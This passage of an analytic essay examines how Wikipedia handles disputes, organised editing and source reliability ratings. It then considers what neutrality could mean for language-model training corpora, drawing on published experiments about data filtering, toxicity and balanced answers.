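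Shi's explanation depends on opponents staying to argue, while Steinsson's depends on some of them leaving. Both can be correct if the people who left were mainly promoters of pseudoscience and those who stayed included ordinary partisans of left and right. But a procedure that wears down believers in miracle cures can also wear down a well-informed minority, and we can't tell from the quality of the resulting articles what that minority would have added.

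Some disputes never reach a decision. Jane Im and colleagues found in 2018 that many requests for comment that could have benefited from a formal closure never got one. In The Signpost (2026), Lodewijk, a Dutch editor and researcher on deliberation, blames the format, which requires participants to suggest ideas, refine the wording, persuade each other, show how much support there is and give the outcome legitimacy, all in a single discussion. A closer on a large Wikipedia may have to find a consensus in 200 comments, while discussions on a small one can end because nobody replies. Lodewijk accepts that Wikipedians argue well and from shared principles, and suggests borrowing from Taiwan, where a tool called Polis helped people find common ground on regulating Uber.

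Editors also rely heavily on experience to apply the written rules. *Seeing Like an AI*, reviewed in the same issue, tested whether language models could apply the neutrality policy. Given equal numbers of biased and unbiased edits, the models classified 64% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the models rewrote biased passages, they removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed but also made many unnecessary changes.

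These models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current models. The more lasting finding is that the paid online raters judged the models' versions more neutral than the editors' versions in 70% of comparisons. Experienced editors and the general public apparently mean somewhat different things by neutrality.

### Who takes part

Hundreds of thousands of people edit Wikipedia each month, but few take part in its major decisions. Lodewijk reports that 150 participants count as a meaningful turnout for a request for comment on English Wikipedia, and 50 on Dutch Wikipedia. Joining in takes a lot of reading, which favours a small group of enthusiasts. They often wrote the existing rules, so they may take a proposal for change as criticism of their own work.

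Defenders can reply that if 150 unrepresentative editors follow the due weight rule, the result should reflect the sources and not the editors' own opinions, and that a closer can discard arguments that ignore the rule. This reply is good where sources are easy to find and rank, but weaker on Gaza, where editors had to decide which scholars to count. One editor complained to Jewish Journal about the shortage of pro-Israel academics among the sources. That shortage could reflect the real balance of scholarship, the choices of the people who searched, or both.

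The restriction on new accounts involves a similar trade-off. It makes manipulation harder, but the World Jewish Congress has complained that it leaves many Israelis unable to edit articles on subjects they know well. Many experienced editors are allowed to edit articles on the Gaza war and Zionism but avoid them because the arguments are so unpleasant.

Britta Gustafson, an editor since Wikipedia's first year, writes in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) that articles on less famous subjects don't get consistent attention. She has recently corrected bias and disinformation in articles on AI regulation, Balkan politicians and LGBTQ rights in Nigeria. Gustafson thinks the existing rules are adequate but applying them takes a great deal of patient work. Her examples also show that an article can stay biased until somebody with the time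 and skill to fix it happens to read it.

### Organised campaigns

An organised group can change the result more easily when turnout is small. In 2008, leaked emails appeared to show that CAMERA, a pro-Israel media watchdog, was planning to have supporters become administrators while hiding their interest in the conflict. At least five editors received lifetime bans. In 2024, *Jewish Insider* reported that members of Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian coalition, had used the chat service Discord to choose articles and request changes. The investigation attributed 260 edits on 114 articles to the group, a figure it called conservative.

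The Arbitration Committee has punished coordination by editors on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Early in 2024 it banned three editors involved in a pro-Israel campaign, and in December it banned two pro-Palestinian editors and restricted three others. But it can act only on campaigns that somebody discovers.

Banning an editor also doesn't correct what the editor wrote. The ADL's October 2026 report *Damage Done* complains that the work of banned editors remains unreviewed. The ADL is a party to the dispute, and editors have rated it unreliable on this subject, but the complaint identifies a real consequence of the Committee not ruling on content. Volunteers have to recheck a banned editor's contributions, and nobody can order them to.

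Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) makes the opposite accusation, that the ADL and others have campaigned to expose and intimidate editors and to put pressure on the Committee. Tech for Palestine is also a party to the dispute. Both organisations have reason to care about more than Wikipedia's own readers, because its text also reaches people through AI systems.

### Larry Sanger's challenge

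Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, thinks the system needs replacing. In 2025 he published "Nine Theses", which include proposals to end decision-making by consensus, allow competing articles on the same subject and abolish lists of disfavoured sources. In 2026 he drafted a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity" to change how Wikipedia represents viewpoints, religions, parties and nationalities.

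Current Wikipedia policy forbids competing articles on the same subject because they would remove the pressure on opponents to write one account together, though they would also spare editors a fight over a single first sentence. Editors applied this principle when they merged the two Nuseirat articles.

On June 22, 2026, the community banned Sanger from Wikipedia. The Signpost reports that he was accused of canvassing his 90,000 followers on X for support. The administrator who closed the discussion found a clear consensus that Sanger had canvassed outside Wikipedia and was not there to build the encyclopedia. Many editors also feared that he was encouraging people to reveal editors' identities. Milder penalties, such as keeping Sanger out of policy discussions, had significant support but no consensus.

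Canvassing means selectively inviting people who are likely to take one's side. Gustafson explains that invitations made outside Wikipedia also keep other editors from checking who has come and why. She adds that proposing the project was not an offence, although Sanger's supporters often describe the ban as punishment for his views.

Sanger denies canvassing. Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, quotes him calling Wikipedia a "mob-rule anarchy" and the discussion a "kangaroo court". His complaint about procedure has some basis, because a ban discussion should stay open for at least 72 hours and an administrator banned him before then. 404 Media reports that administrators lifted the ban and reimposed it once the time had passed. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator, replied that Sanger had ignored a warning two months earlier and had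 tried to turn an open community discussion into a kind of trial.

The early ban was a mistake that administrators corrected, and it probably didn't affect the result. A more serious problem is that the people Sanger had criticised could judge him, and no outside body heard the case. A community can have good reasons to exclude someone who recruits supporters from outside, but it will struggle to convince that person's followers, who trust Wikipedia's neutrality least, that it acted fairly.

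### Pressure from governments

Some governments have tried to influence Wikipedia from outside these procedures. In April 2025 Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney for Washington, DC, accused the Wikimedia Foundation of letting foreign actors spread propaganda and suggested that this could breach the terms of its tax-exempt status. Twenty-three members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the Foundation asking for data on content disputes and administrators' actions. In August, Republicans on the House oversight committee opened an investigation into alleged bias. In Britain, the concern was a general internet regulation, the Online Safety Act. The Signpost reported in July 2026 that Wikipedia had avoided the Act's strictest category of duties for the time being.

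Legislators can reasonably ask how such a widely read source handles manipulation, some of which is real. But the Foundation doesn't write the articles. To satisfy a government that wanted different wording, it would have to overrule the volunteers, replacing their procedures with a decision made under threat. *Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine and colleagues, 2026), which examines Wikipedia articles about US politicians around the 2024 election, notes that few studies have looked at how editors respond to political pressure.

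Outside groups can also put pressure on the editors themselves. In January 2025, *The Forward* reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to identify Wikipedia editors whose work it considered antisemitic. Most of Wikipedia's procedures depend on people being able to argue under a pseudonym without risking their jobs or safety. The Wikimedia Foundation has been enlarging its human rights team to protect volunteers. Without that protection, editors who feared exposure would stop working on an article, and an outside group could change it without winning a discussion.

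## How Wikipedia rates the reliability of sources

Because disputes on Wikipedia depend on whether sources are reliable, editors spent years repeating the same arguments about the same newspapers and websites. In 2018, volunteers on English Wikipedia began collecting the results of these arguments in the perennial sources list, which rates each frequently disputed source and links to the discussions behind the rating.

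As of May 2024, Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, used five ratings:

| Rating | Usual grounds | What editors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | A reputation for accuracy, fact-checking and correcting errors | Cite it within its field, after judging how much weight it deserves |
| No consensus | Editors disagree, or the answer depends on the subject | Decide case by case |
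| Generally unreliable | Poor fact-checking, no editorial team, or text that users post themselves | Normally avoid it, and never use it for information about a living person |
| Deprecated | A request for comment found the source unfit in nearly all circumstances | Cite it only in rare cases, such as for its description of itself |
| Blacklisted | Persistent abuse, usually spam links | Link to it only if the specific link has an exemption |

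Deprecation exists mainly to save editors from repeatedly discussing the same bad sources. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, an editor who tries to cite a deprecated source usually sees a warning, but can dismiss it. A program also removes links to these sources when they are added by unregistered users or accounts less than seven days old. Blacklisting is a separate, stricter measure in which the software blocks editors from saving the link.

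A rating doesn't settle every use of a source, though newspapers have often described the list as a set of banned sources. An opinion column in a generally reliable newspaper is still opinion, and editors expect stronger sources than news reports for medical claims. Editors rate X (formerly Twitter) as generally unreliable, as Johnson and colleagues note, but they may still cite a person's posts for what that person says about themselves. A source's absence from the list means only that nobody has seriously questioned it. The source may be excellent, obscure or, like the satirical site *The Onion*, so obviously unsuitable that editors don't need to discuss it.

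Editors still cite many sources with poor ratings. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) examined the Wikipedia articles with a Grokipedia counterpart, which are mostly popular ones. Sources rated generally unreliable made up 2.9% of the citations, and 21.8% of the articles cited at least one.

### How editors reach, record and reopen a rating

Most ratings begin on the Reliable Sources Noticeboard, where editors compare a source's record with Wikipedia's guideline. Before they add a source to the list, they generally expect two significant discussions or one uninterrupted request for comment. A discussion can count as significant with two participants if its heading names the source, or with three if it doesn't. A rating can therefore rest on anything from a handful of comments to the views of more than a hundred people, and readers have to follow the links to see how many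 took part.

Each entry contains the rating, a short summary, the year of the latest discussion and links to the main discussions. Editors who update an entry may only summarise what others have already argued. Anyone with a new argument has to take it to the noticeboard first. When in doubt, editors should rely on the discussions instead of the rating.

An editor can reopen a rating if the source has changed, or if there is new evidence or a new argument. If a request for comment produced the rating, only a newer request for comment can overturn it, unless the result is clearly out of date. An entry is marked "stale" after four calendar years without a noticeboard discussion, but its rating normally stays in force. Other editors may treat repeated challenges to a recent decision as disruptive. According to Wikipedia's new page patrol source guide, challenging a listed rating is much less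 likely to produce a new consensus than challenging a source that only one discussion supports.

Some challenges do succeed. In 2019 editors deprecated a batch of sources associated with Russian disinformation, including the television channel 112 Ukraine. A year later, other editors pointed out that nobody had discussed that channel individually. In the discussion that followed, editors agreed that the channel was generally unreliable but not that it should be deprecated. They removed it from the blacklist because the proper process had not been followed in adding it.

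The ratings appear to change what editors cite. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) tracked 54 deprecated and blacklisted domains. Before the ratings list existed, 0.95% of articles cited at least one of them, and by March 2022 only 0.17% did. The share of articles citing sites from an outside list of 791 misleading or satirical news sites stayed at 0.65%, which suggests that the fall was not just part of a general improvement in sourcing. The study also found that a bad rating cuts the median life of a citation to a third, but that finding leaves out the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* because editors were still arguing about them, so it is weaker evidence about the most contested sources.

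### Reasons, subjects and dates

The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, became the first deprecated source in February 2017. The summary that closed the discussion cited the paper's "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". *The Right's War on Wikipedia* (2025), a post on the blog The Wikipedian, gives the example of a false report about a Nigerian hotel selling human meat. The summary also recorded opponents' point that the paper may have been more reliable in the past, so editors can still argue for citing an old article.

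Because editors had published their reasons, outsiders could dispute them. *The Times* objected in an editorial that the decision seemed to reflect dislike of the *Mail*'s opinions more than concern for accuracy. Editors reviewed the decision in a second request for comment (in 2018 by some accounts, 2019 according to Wikipedia's own table) and upheld it. Editors who propose deprecating other sources now usually borrow wording from the 2017 summary. This makes decisions more consistent, but editors end up judging very different publications in terms first written for one tabloid.

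Editors have argued at greater length about Fox News, in a debate with more than 100 participants and hundreds of thousands of words. In 2010 they decided that it was politically biased but generally reliable. In July 2020 they stopped rating it generally reliable for politics and science, because it had played down the Covid-19 pandemic, allegedly spread misinformation about climate change, and reported on nonexistent "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities. In 2022 they settled on "marginally reliable" for those two subjects and ruled out using Fox to support exceptional claims. By June 2024 the rating for both subjects had fallen to generally unreliable.

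These downgrades did not cover Fox's reporting on other subjects or its local stations. Rating by subject lets editors keep sound reporting that a single rating for the whole outlet would exclude, although editors still have to decide whether a story about vaccine rules for athletes is sport or politics. The case also shows that editors judge bias separately from reliability. A biased source may need attribution so that readers know whose view it is, but a low rating requires evidence that the source makes factual errors or fails to correct them.

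The entry for the technology site CNET gives different ratings for different periods. Editors consider CNET generally reliable until October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought it. They reached no consensus on the following two years, when they thought its editorial standards had slipped. In February 2023, they rated it generally unreliable from November 2022 onward, because it had begun publishing error-filled articles written by AI. Editors also divide the Russian news site Lenta.ru by date, deprecating only what it has published since March 12, 2014. Common Crawl holds snapshots from many years, so a curator who blocked either site's whole domain would also discard the older text that editors have no complaint about.

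The discussion of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) in 2024 produced the narrowest ratings of the four. About 120 editors argued for two months over three separate questions and gave each its own answer:

- On the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including whether pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic, the ADL is generally unreliable.
- On antisemitism where Israel and Zionism are not involved, it is roughly reliable.
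- Its database of hate symbols is reliable for the existence of a symbol and simple facts about it, but not for more complex details such as the symbol's history.

The administrator who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and had published misinformation without retracting it. The ADL called the downgrade part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. The Wikimedia Foundation declined to intervene. Limiting the downgrade to certain topics did not prevent the anger, and some headlines implied a complete ban, but editors could still cite the ADL about American extremist groups.

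### Whether the ratings follow politics

The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative American group, published the best-known version of the charge in February 2025. It compared Wikipedia's ratings with those of AllSides, a company that classifies media by political leaning. According to AllSides' summary of the findings, Wikipedia rated none of the outlets that AllSides classifies as right or leaning right as "generally reliable". The Washington Examiner reports that Wikipedia blocks 16% of left-leaning outlets. MRC Free Speech America's *Wikipedia effectively blacklists ALL Right-Leaning Media, Including Newsmax* concludes that Wikipedia relies exclusively on "leftist, legacy media".

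"Blacklists" is the wrong word for many of these outlets. *National Review*, for example, has a "no consensus" rating, so editors can cite it where the context supports it. The Wikipedian also names right-leaning publications that editors do consider reliable, including *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Telegraph*, *Reason* and the defunct *Weekly Standard*. This doesn't refute the MRC's count, because the two sides classify outlets differently. The MRC went by AllSides' labels, while The Wikipedian counted newspapers with conservative opinion pages and independent reporting. (Wikipedia's editors could not agree in 2022 on whether AllSides itself is reliable, partly because some of its ratings draw on surveys of users.)

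Comparing similar outlets is more informative than counting all of them. The article *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* contrasts Wikipedia's ratings of two New York tabloids, the right-leaning *Post* (generally unreliable on most subjects) and the left-leaning *Daily News* (generally reliable). It adds that two Chinese state outlets, *China Daily* and Xinhua, have the milder "no consensus" rating. But editors have deprecated other Chinese state media, such as *Global Times*, as well as the left-wing American sites Occupy Democrats and MintPress News. They rate two other left-wing American sites, AlterNet and Daily Kos, as generally unreliable.

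*Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (Yang and Colavizza, 2022) also found a tilt, with the news sources that Wikipedia cites leaning moderately liberal. The study estimated each outlet's politics from its audience. According to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023), the data came from the Facebook followers of 20,448 news outlets, on a five-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. The study took factual ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and PsyPost reports that the liberal leaning remained after the study accounted for reliability.

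That last result counts against the idea that accuracy explains the whole gap. However, Yang and Colavizza measured which outlets editors cite, not how editors rate them, and they had both scores for only 10.4% of citations. An outlet's followers are also an imperfect guide to its content. Johnson and colleagues add that bias can vary a great deal between stories from the same outlet, and that some of it comes from the media's choice of what to cover.

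Evidence on whether Wikipedia's ratings match outside ratings is mixed. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the sources cited by Wikipedia and Grokipedia twice, first using the perennial sources list and then using scores that combine several expert ratings. Both times, Wikipedia's sources were rated more reliable than Grokipedia's. But *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) found only a loose match between the list and outside ratings based on Media Bias/Fact Check.

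Defenders reply that bias alone is not a ground for a low rating. The Wikipedian accepts that Wikipedia favours left-leaning sources to some extent, but attributes this to conservative outlets doing less reporting and more commentary. The written rule and the discussions support the claim about bias, since editors justified their decisions on Fox and the *Daily Mail* by pointing to false stories. They don't show that editors searched equally hard for false stories elsewhere. Editors also refuse to spare a source because others just as bad have not been deprecated, since that argument could protect every bad source in turn. They therefore judge outlets one at a time, and the people who choose which outlet to challenge next can bias the list even if every decision is sound.

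A skew therefore seems likely, but its cause is still unknown. A better test would be to have people check a random sample of stories from comparable outlets for errors, without knowing who published them, and then compare the error rates with the ratings.

### Other languages

All of these ratings come from English Wikipedia. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) found that only 12 language editions had a list of source ratings in May 2023, and that editors were actively maintaining six of them. The Persian list covered 14 sources, and Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media. Only 15% of the sources on the Russian list and 17.5% of those on the Chinese list also appeared on the English list.

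Editors in different languages may reasonably disagree about a source, or there may be too few of them to check it. The study found signs of both. The Chinese tabloid *Global Times* appeared often in Chinese Wikipedia although English editors had deprecated it, and 181 editions still cited the *Daily Mail*. Translation spreads some of these citations. In Uzbek Wikipedia, 73% of the pages that cited a source deprecated or blacklisted in English had begun as translations, compared with under 5% in large editions such as German and Japanese. A curator who applied the English ratings to a multilingual corpus would impose one community's judgments on all the others, but most languages have no list of their own to use instead.

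### Comparison with blocklists and classifiers

Developers of training data usually judge web text with a blocklist of domains or a quality classifier. Both methods can cover far more text than Wikipedia's volunteers can.

| | Perennial sources list | Domain blocklist | Quality classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A source, sometimes only on one subject or in one period | A whole website | A single page |
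| Reasons | A summary and links to the full argument | At most a category, such as "adult" | A score |
| Review | A new public discussion | At the maintainer's discretion | A new threshold or retraining, at the developer's discretion |
| Cost per decision | From a few comments to months of argument | Low | Close to nothing |
| Number covered | About a thousand domains | As many as someone has listed | Every page in the crawl |

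The number of domains on Wikipedia's list depends on when and how they are counted, since one entry can cover dozens of related sites. D'Ignazi and colleagues counted 1,193 in March 2023. They also found citations to 376,566 different domains in articles on just five topics across many languages. Editors added an average of about 240 domains a year to the list from 2018 to 2023. At that pace, they would need about 1,500 years to rate all the cited domains.

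Still, the list covers more of what people read than you would expect from its length, because editors discuss the sources that others use. In Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues' data, 356 listed domains appeared in 20.1% of English articles. Major newspapers account for much of that, but the list's 54 worst-rated domains also appeared in more articles before the list existed than the 791 sites on the outside list of misleading news. A curator with limited time could similarly start with the domains that supply the most tokens.

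Software could extend the ratings to more sources. D'Ignazi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a domain was reliable from its editing history, such as how long citations to it survived. On English articles about climate change, the classifier caught 83% of the unreliable domains, and 83% of the domains it flagged were unreliable. For languages with medium-sized communities, the F1 score fell from about 0.80 to 0.65.

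The classifier learned from editors' ratings, so it would repeat any political skew in them without giving a reason that anyone could contest. It also reduced five ratings to two and left out the "no consensus" sources, which are the hardest to judge. Its accuracy may partly reflect the list's influence, because editors remove citations to a source faster once it has a bad rating. It could help volunteers decide which sources to discuss next, but it makes too many errors to replace the discussion.

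A curator who imported the ratings would also face the problem that they are about whether an encyclopedia should cite a source for a fact. Wikipedia's editors rate arXiv, a repository of research papers, as generally unreliable because authors publish there themselves, though the editors make an exception for established experts. But Ai2 repeated the arXiv papers in its data when it trained Olmo 3. The editors give Wikipedia the same low rating because anyone can change it, but OpenAI used it as an example of good text. A filter that applied the ratings mechanically would remove both arXiv and Wikipedia.

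## What neutrality could mean for a training corpus

Nobody has settled what would make a training corpus neutral, although Wikipedia's editors have worked out in detail what makes an article neutral. A neutral corpus could mirror the web, contain equal amounts of text for opposing views, or give each view due weight, according to its prominence in reliable sources. Perhaps the corpus doesn't have to be balanced, as long as the model's answers are even-handed.

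None of these would be completely neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that the political centre is also a position, and that doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutral procedures, aims and effects, and argued that neutral effects were impossible.

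### Mirroring the web

The best argument for a corpus that mirrors published text is that the procedure is neutral. The curator takes what people have published, in the amounts they published it in, and never has to judge anyone's opinions.

A corpus that mirrors published text favours whoever publishes and copies the most, as an unfiltered crawl does. It would include all the scripted news that Waight and colleagues found on the Chinese web, so a curator who left that news in would help the government that scripted it.

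The web also has no single set of proportions to copy. A curator has to decide whether an article that appears on 500 sites counts once or 500 times. Publishers who block crawlers are missing from a crawled corpus even if millions of people still read them.

### Equal volume for opposed views

Including equal amounts of text from each side of a dispute stops one side from dominating by publishing more, and the curator doesn't have to decide who is right. This approach is attractive for questions on which people can reasonably disagree, and an auditor can check the result by counting.

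Including equal volumes of text from each side works badly when one side is wrong. Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) quote in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, editors should not set Simon Wiesenthal's account of the Holocaust beside David Irving's denial as if the two had similar support. A corpus with equal volumes of each would present them that way. Fisher and colleagues add that the quality of text may differ between political camps, so a developer might have to include less reliable text to reach a balance.

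A model trained equally on both sides of a question may not learn to favor the true one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the model gave it 48.8%, showing no preference for the truth. In a separate test with a different false rule, the correct solution got 55.6%, so consistency can't be the whole explanation. If political claims behave like these math problems, which the experiment doesn't establish, giving both sides equal volume would protect least against false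 doctrines that are internally consistent.

Two viewpoints can take up equal space in a corpus without influencing the model equally. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each in different styles. They trained Llama 2 7B on equal numbers of both versions, then compared the probabilities it assigned to each version's facts. The newspaper-style version's facts were more probable than the social media version's in 60.7% of comparisons, and the correctly spelled version's were more probable than the poorly spelled version's in 59.5%. If one political camp wrote mostly news articles and the other mostly forum posts, a corpus with equal numbers of documents from each would probably favour the first.

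### What parity would do to Dolma 3

A defender of equal volume could apply it only to broad political camps, such as left and right. Ceron and colleagues labelled 18,196 of the 473,837 Dolma 3 documents in their sample as left-leaning (3.84%) and 10,260 as right-leaning (2.17%). To reach parity by deletion, a developer would have to drop

(18,196 − 10,260) ÷ 18,196 = 43.6%

of the left-leaning documents. To reach it by repetition, the developer would train on the right-leaning ones 18,196 ÷ 10,260 = 1.77 times. Either would be technically easy. The deletion would remove only 1.7% of all documents, and Ai2 already repeats some web pages up to seven times.

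However, the classifier does not detect left and right equally well. Its precision is the share of the documents it gives a label that deserve the label, and its recall is the share of the deserving documents that it finds. One can use both to correct a count:

estimated number = labelled number × precision ÷ recall

Ceron and colleagues measured these rates on US news articles and on a small set of Dolma documents that people had labelled by policy stance. The table applies each set of rates to the Dolma 3 counts.

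| Basis | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right | Left-leaning documents to drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own counts | 18,196 | 10,260 | 1.77 | 44% |
| Corrected with rates on news articles | 25,600 | 10,900 | 2.34 | 57% |
| Corrected with rates on Dolma documents | 21,800 | 9,800 | 2.22 | 55% |

A developer can delete only the documents that the classifier finds. At the rates for news articles, it finds 59% of left-leaning documents, so deleting 57% of all left-leaning documents would mean removing about 97% of the ones it finds. Most of the remaining left-leaning documents would be ones the classifier had missed.

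The corrected ratios may also be wrong, because the classifier's error rates may be different on the open web. In the news test, it labelled 14% of the neutral articles as left or right. At that rate it would have flagged 14% of a corpus with no political text, yet it flagged only 6% of Dolma 3, so it evidently behaves differently on ordinary web pages. Neutral documents made up 39% of the news test and none of the other test, but about 94% of Dolma 3. When neutral pages are that common, even a low false-alarm rate can add many of them to the left and right counts.

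The calculation also uses American definitions of left and right. The classifier's instructions describe left-leaning text as biased toward "Democratic/progressive viewpoints" and right-leaning text as biased toward "Republican/conservative viewpoints". They list "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. By this standard, a British Conservative's defence of the National Health Service could count as left-leaning, and an argument between Argentina's Peronists and their opponents fits poorly. Centrist documents count as neutral, so parity between left and right would not balance the centre against either side.

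Left- and right-leaning documents also cover partly different subjects. Ceron and colleagues found more about renewable energy, affordable housing and minority rights on the left, and more about taxation, gun laws and Christianity on the right. Deleting 44% of the left-leaning documents would leave the model with less text about housing, and might not balance the remaining opinions on it. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend equal balance, and they warn that giving every opinion an equal chance could extend to defences of Nazism.

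### Due weight by reliable sources

Due weight avoids the worst results of both earlier proposals. A thousand copies of a scripted article would carry no more weight than one, and Holocaust denial would get very little space because historians give it very little. A curator could also draw on years of public argument about how to apply the rule.

Weighting views by their prominence in reliable sources requires having such sources. If a government controls every newspaper in a language, applying the rule to that language's press would reproduce the government's opinions. The curator would have to bring in foreign sources and decide which of them to trust. The rule also covers only claims and opinions, so it can't determine how much of the corpus should be jokes, love letters or computer code, which models also learn from.

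Due weight also works differently for a corpus because a corpus is more like an article's sources than the article itself. Johnson and colleagues emphasise that Wikipedia's policy calls for an impartial summary, which editors can write from biased sources. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to the article is the model's answer, but no editor reads and weighs the texts in the corpus before the model learns from them.

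An encyclopedia article can state a fringe view once and name the people who hold it. In a corpus, the same view may appear in thousands of documents whose writers present it as fact. A corpus also isn't divided into articles by topic, so it is unclear which documents a view should be weighed against. For example, geologists rarely argue that the Earth is round, so flat-Earth believers may have written a large share of the pages that argue about its shape but a tiny share of all pages about the Earth.

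Keeping source names with the text might restore some of the missing attribution. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers trained a model on two invented outlets' descriptions of chatbots, along with examples that matched one outlet's descriptions more often. The model learned to follow the more reliable outlet on chatbots for which it had no examples. Li and colleagues found that models also came to favour an invented newspaper if other training text usually agreed with it, but this tendency helps only when the majority is right.

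Models may make less use of such signals when they look up text. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models conflicting web pages and found that the models relied mainly on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored whether it cited scientific work or had a neutral tone. These results come from older models, so they give more reason to test attribution than to assume it would work today.

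An editor can correct a mistake in an article in minutes, but a trained model stays the same until its developer retrains it, even if the balance of reliable sources has shifted. In July 2024, English Wikipedia's editors renamed their article on allegations of genocide in Gaza, but a model whose corpus ended that June would have learned only the old title.

Finally, nobody could apply due weight to billions of documents by hand, so a developer would need software to do it. In *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024), language models were only somewhat better than chance at recognising biased edits, and giving them the text of the neutrality policy made no significant difference. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 83% of the edits as biased, although only half were, while Mistral-Medium labelled too many as neutral.

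If a developer had used these models to filter a corpus for neutrality, the amount of text kept would have depended on which model they chose. Current models may do much better, but the tests covered only tone, which a model can classify from the sentence alone. Judging due weight also requires information about what the reliable sources contain and how many of them support each view.

### Text a model may need in order to recognise it

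An encyclopedia can describe racist abuse without containing much of it. A model trained on very little abuse may be bad at recognising it, which is a reason to keep some text that would fail any standard of reliability.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* provides the most direct evidence, from an experiment that added varying amounts of 4chan text to a fixed amount of C4. The models had one billion parameters, and 4chan supplied up to a quarter of their training text. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it detected toxic statements. The table shows how toxic the models' own output was on one set of prompts, before and after treatment, on a scale from 0 to 100.

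| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of the model's internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The benefit depends heavily on the treatment and shrank once 4chan made up more than about 10% of the text. A developer who releases a model without any such treatment would do better to leave 4chan out.

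*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with very clean text. Training a model only on documents with the safest rating raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 38.8% to 43.8%. The paper attributes this to the model never seeing unsafe text, though the safe subset may have lacked other useful text too. Adding rewritten versions of moderately unsafe pages reduced the figure to 33.6%. One such page, about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Adding examples of refusals and moral lessons lowered the figure to 20.0%.

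This kind of rewriting puts harmful material in context, much as an encyclopedia does. But it gives the developer more editorial power than filtering, because the developer uses a language model to choose what lesson a historical page should teach. Labeling the text is less intrusive. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) marked training samples as toxic or non-toxic instead of deleting the toxic ones. Their best method reduced the probability of toxic output by up to 61% and slightly improved the model's ability to detect bias.

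Other experiments support removing toxic text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that dropping every toxic sentence from a small corpus significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so the extra reduction came from removing toxicity. This is consistent with the 4chan result, because without further treatment that model also produced less toxic text when it was trained on less of it.

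Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medicine filtered out could still recognise medical text. After the same refusal training, a model whose data had individual medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that the filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because abuse consists largely of ordinary words. O'Brien and colleagues similarly propose that filtering can durably remove scientific knowledge but not toxic behaviour.

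Meta decided against comprehensive filtering of unsafe text for Llama 2, according to *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), while the *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026 describes filtering harmful and sexually explicit content. None of the experiments on toxicity tested false political claims. A model might likewise need to read conspiracy theories to recognise them, but Krestnikov's results suggest that developers shouldn't rely on a model to reject a consistent, unlabelled falsehood.

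### Even-handed answers from an uneven corpus

If a corpus has to contain text that nobody would endorse, it may be better to judge neutrality by the model's answers. Users read those answers, and a developer can balance them without rebuilding the corpus. Hoffmann and colleagues had four writers produce 300 examples of more and less neutral answers on controversial American topics. A model trained on them scored 99.08% for neutrality across 1,190 questions, compared with 97.06% for the best alternative method. It did equally well on 30 topics missing from its training examples.

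Their standard differs from Wikipedia's. They allow answers to treat peer-reviewed studies and widespread moral positions equally, because they want people on each side to feel represented. They also excluded topics on which scientists agree. A developer who wants even-handed answers therefore still has to choose between equal treatment and Wikipedia's standard of due weight.

Declining to take a side still involves a choice. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user asking how much of a budget should go to schools. A model that avoids the question by replying that schools currently get 30% may seem to endorse that figure.

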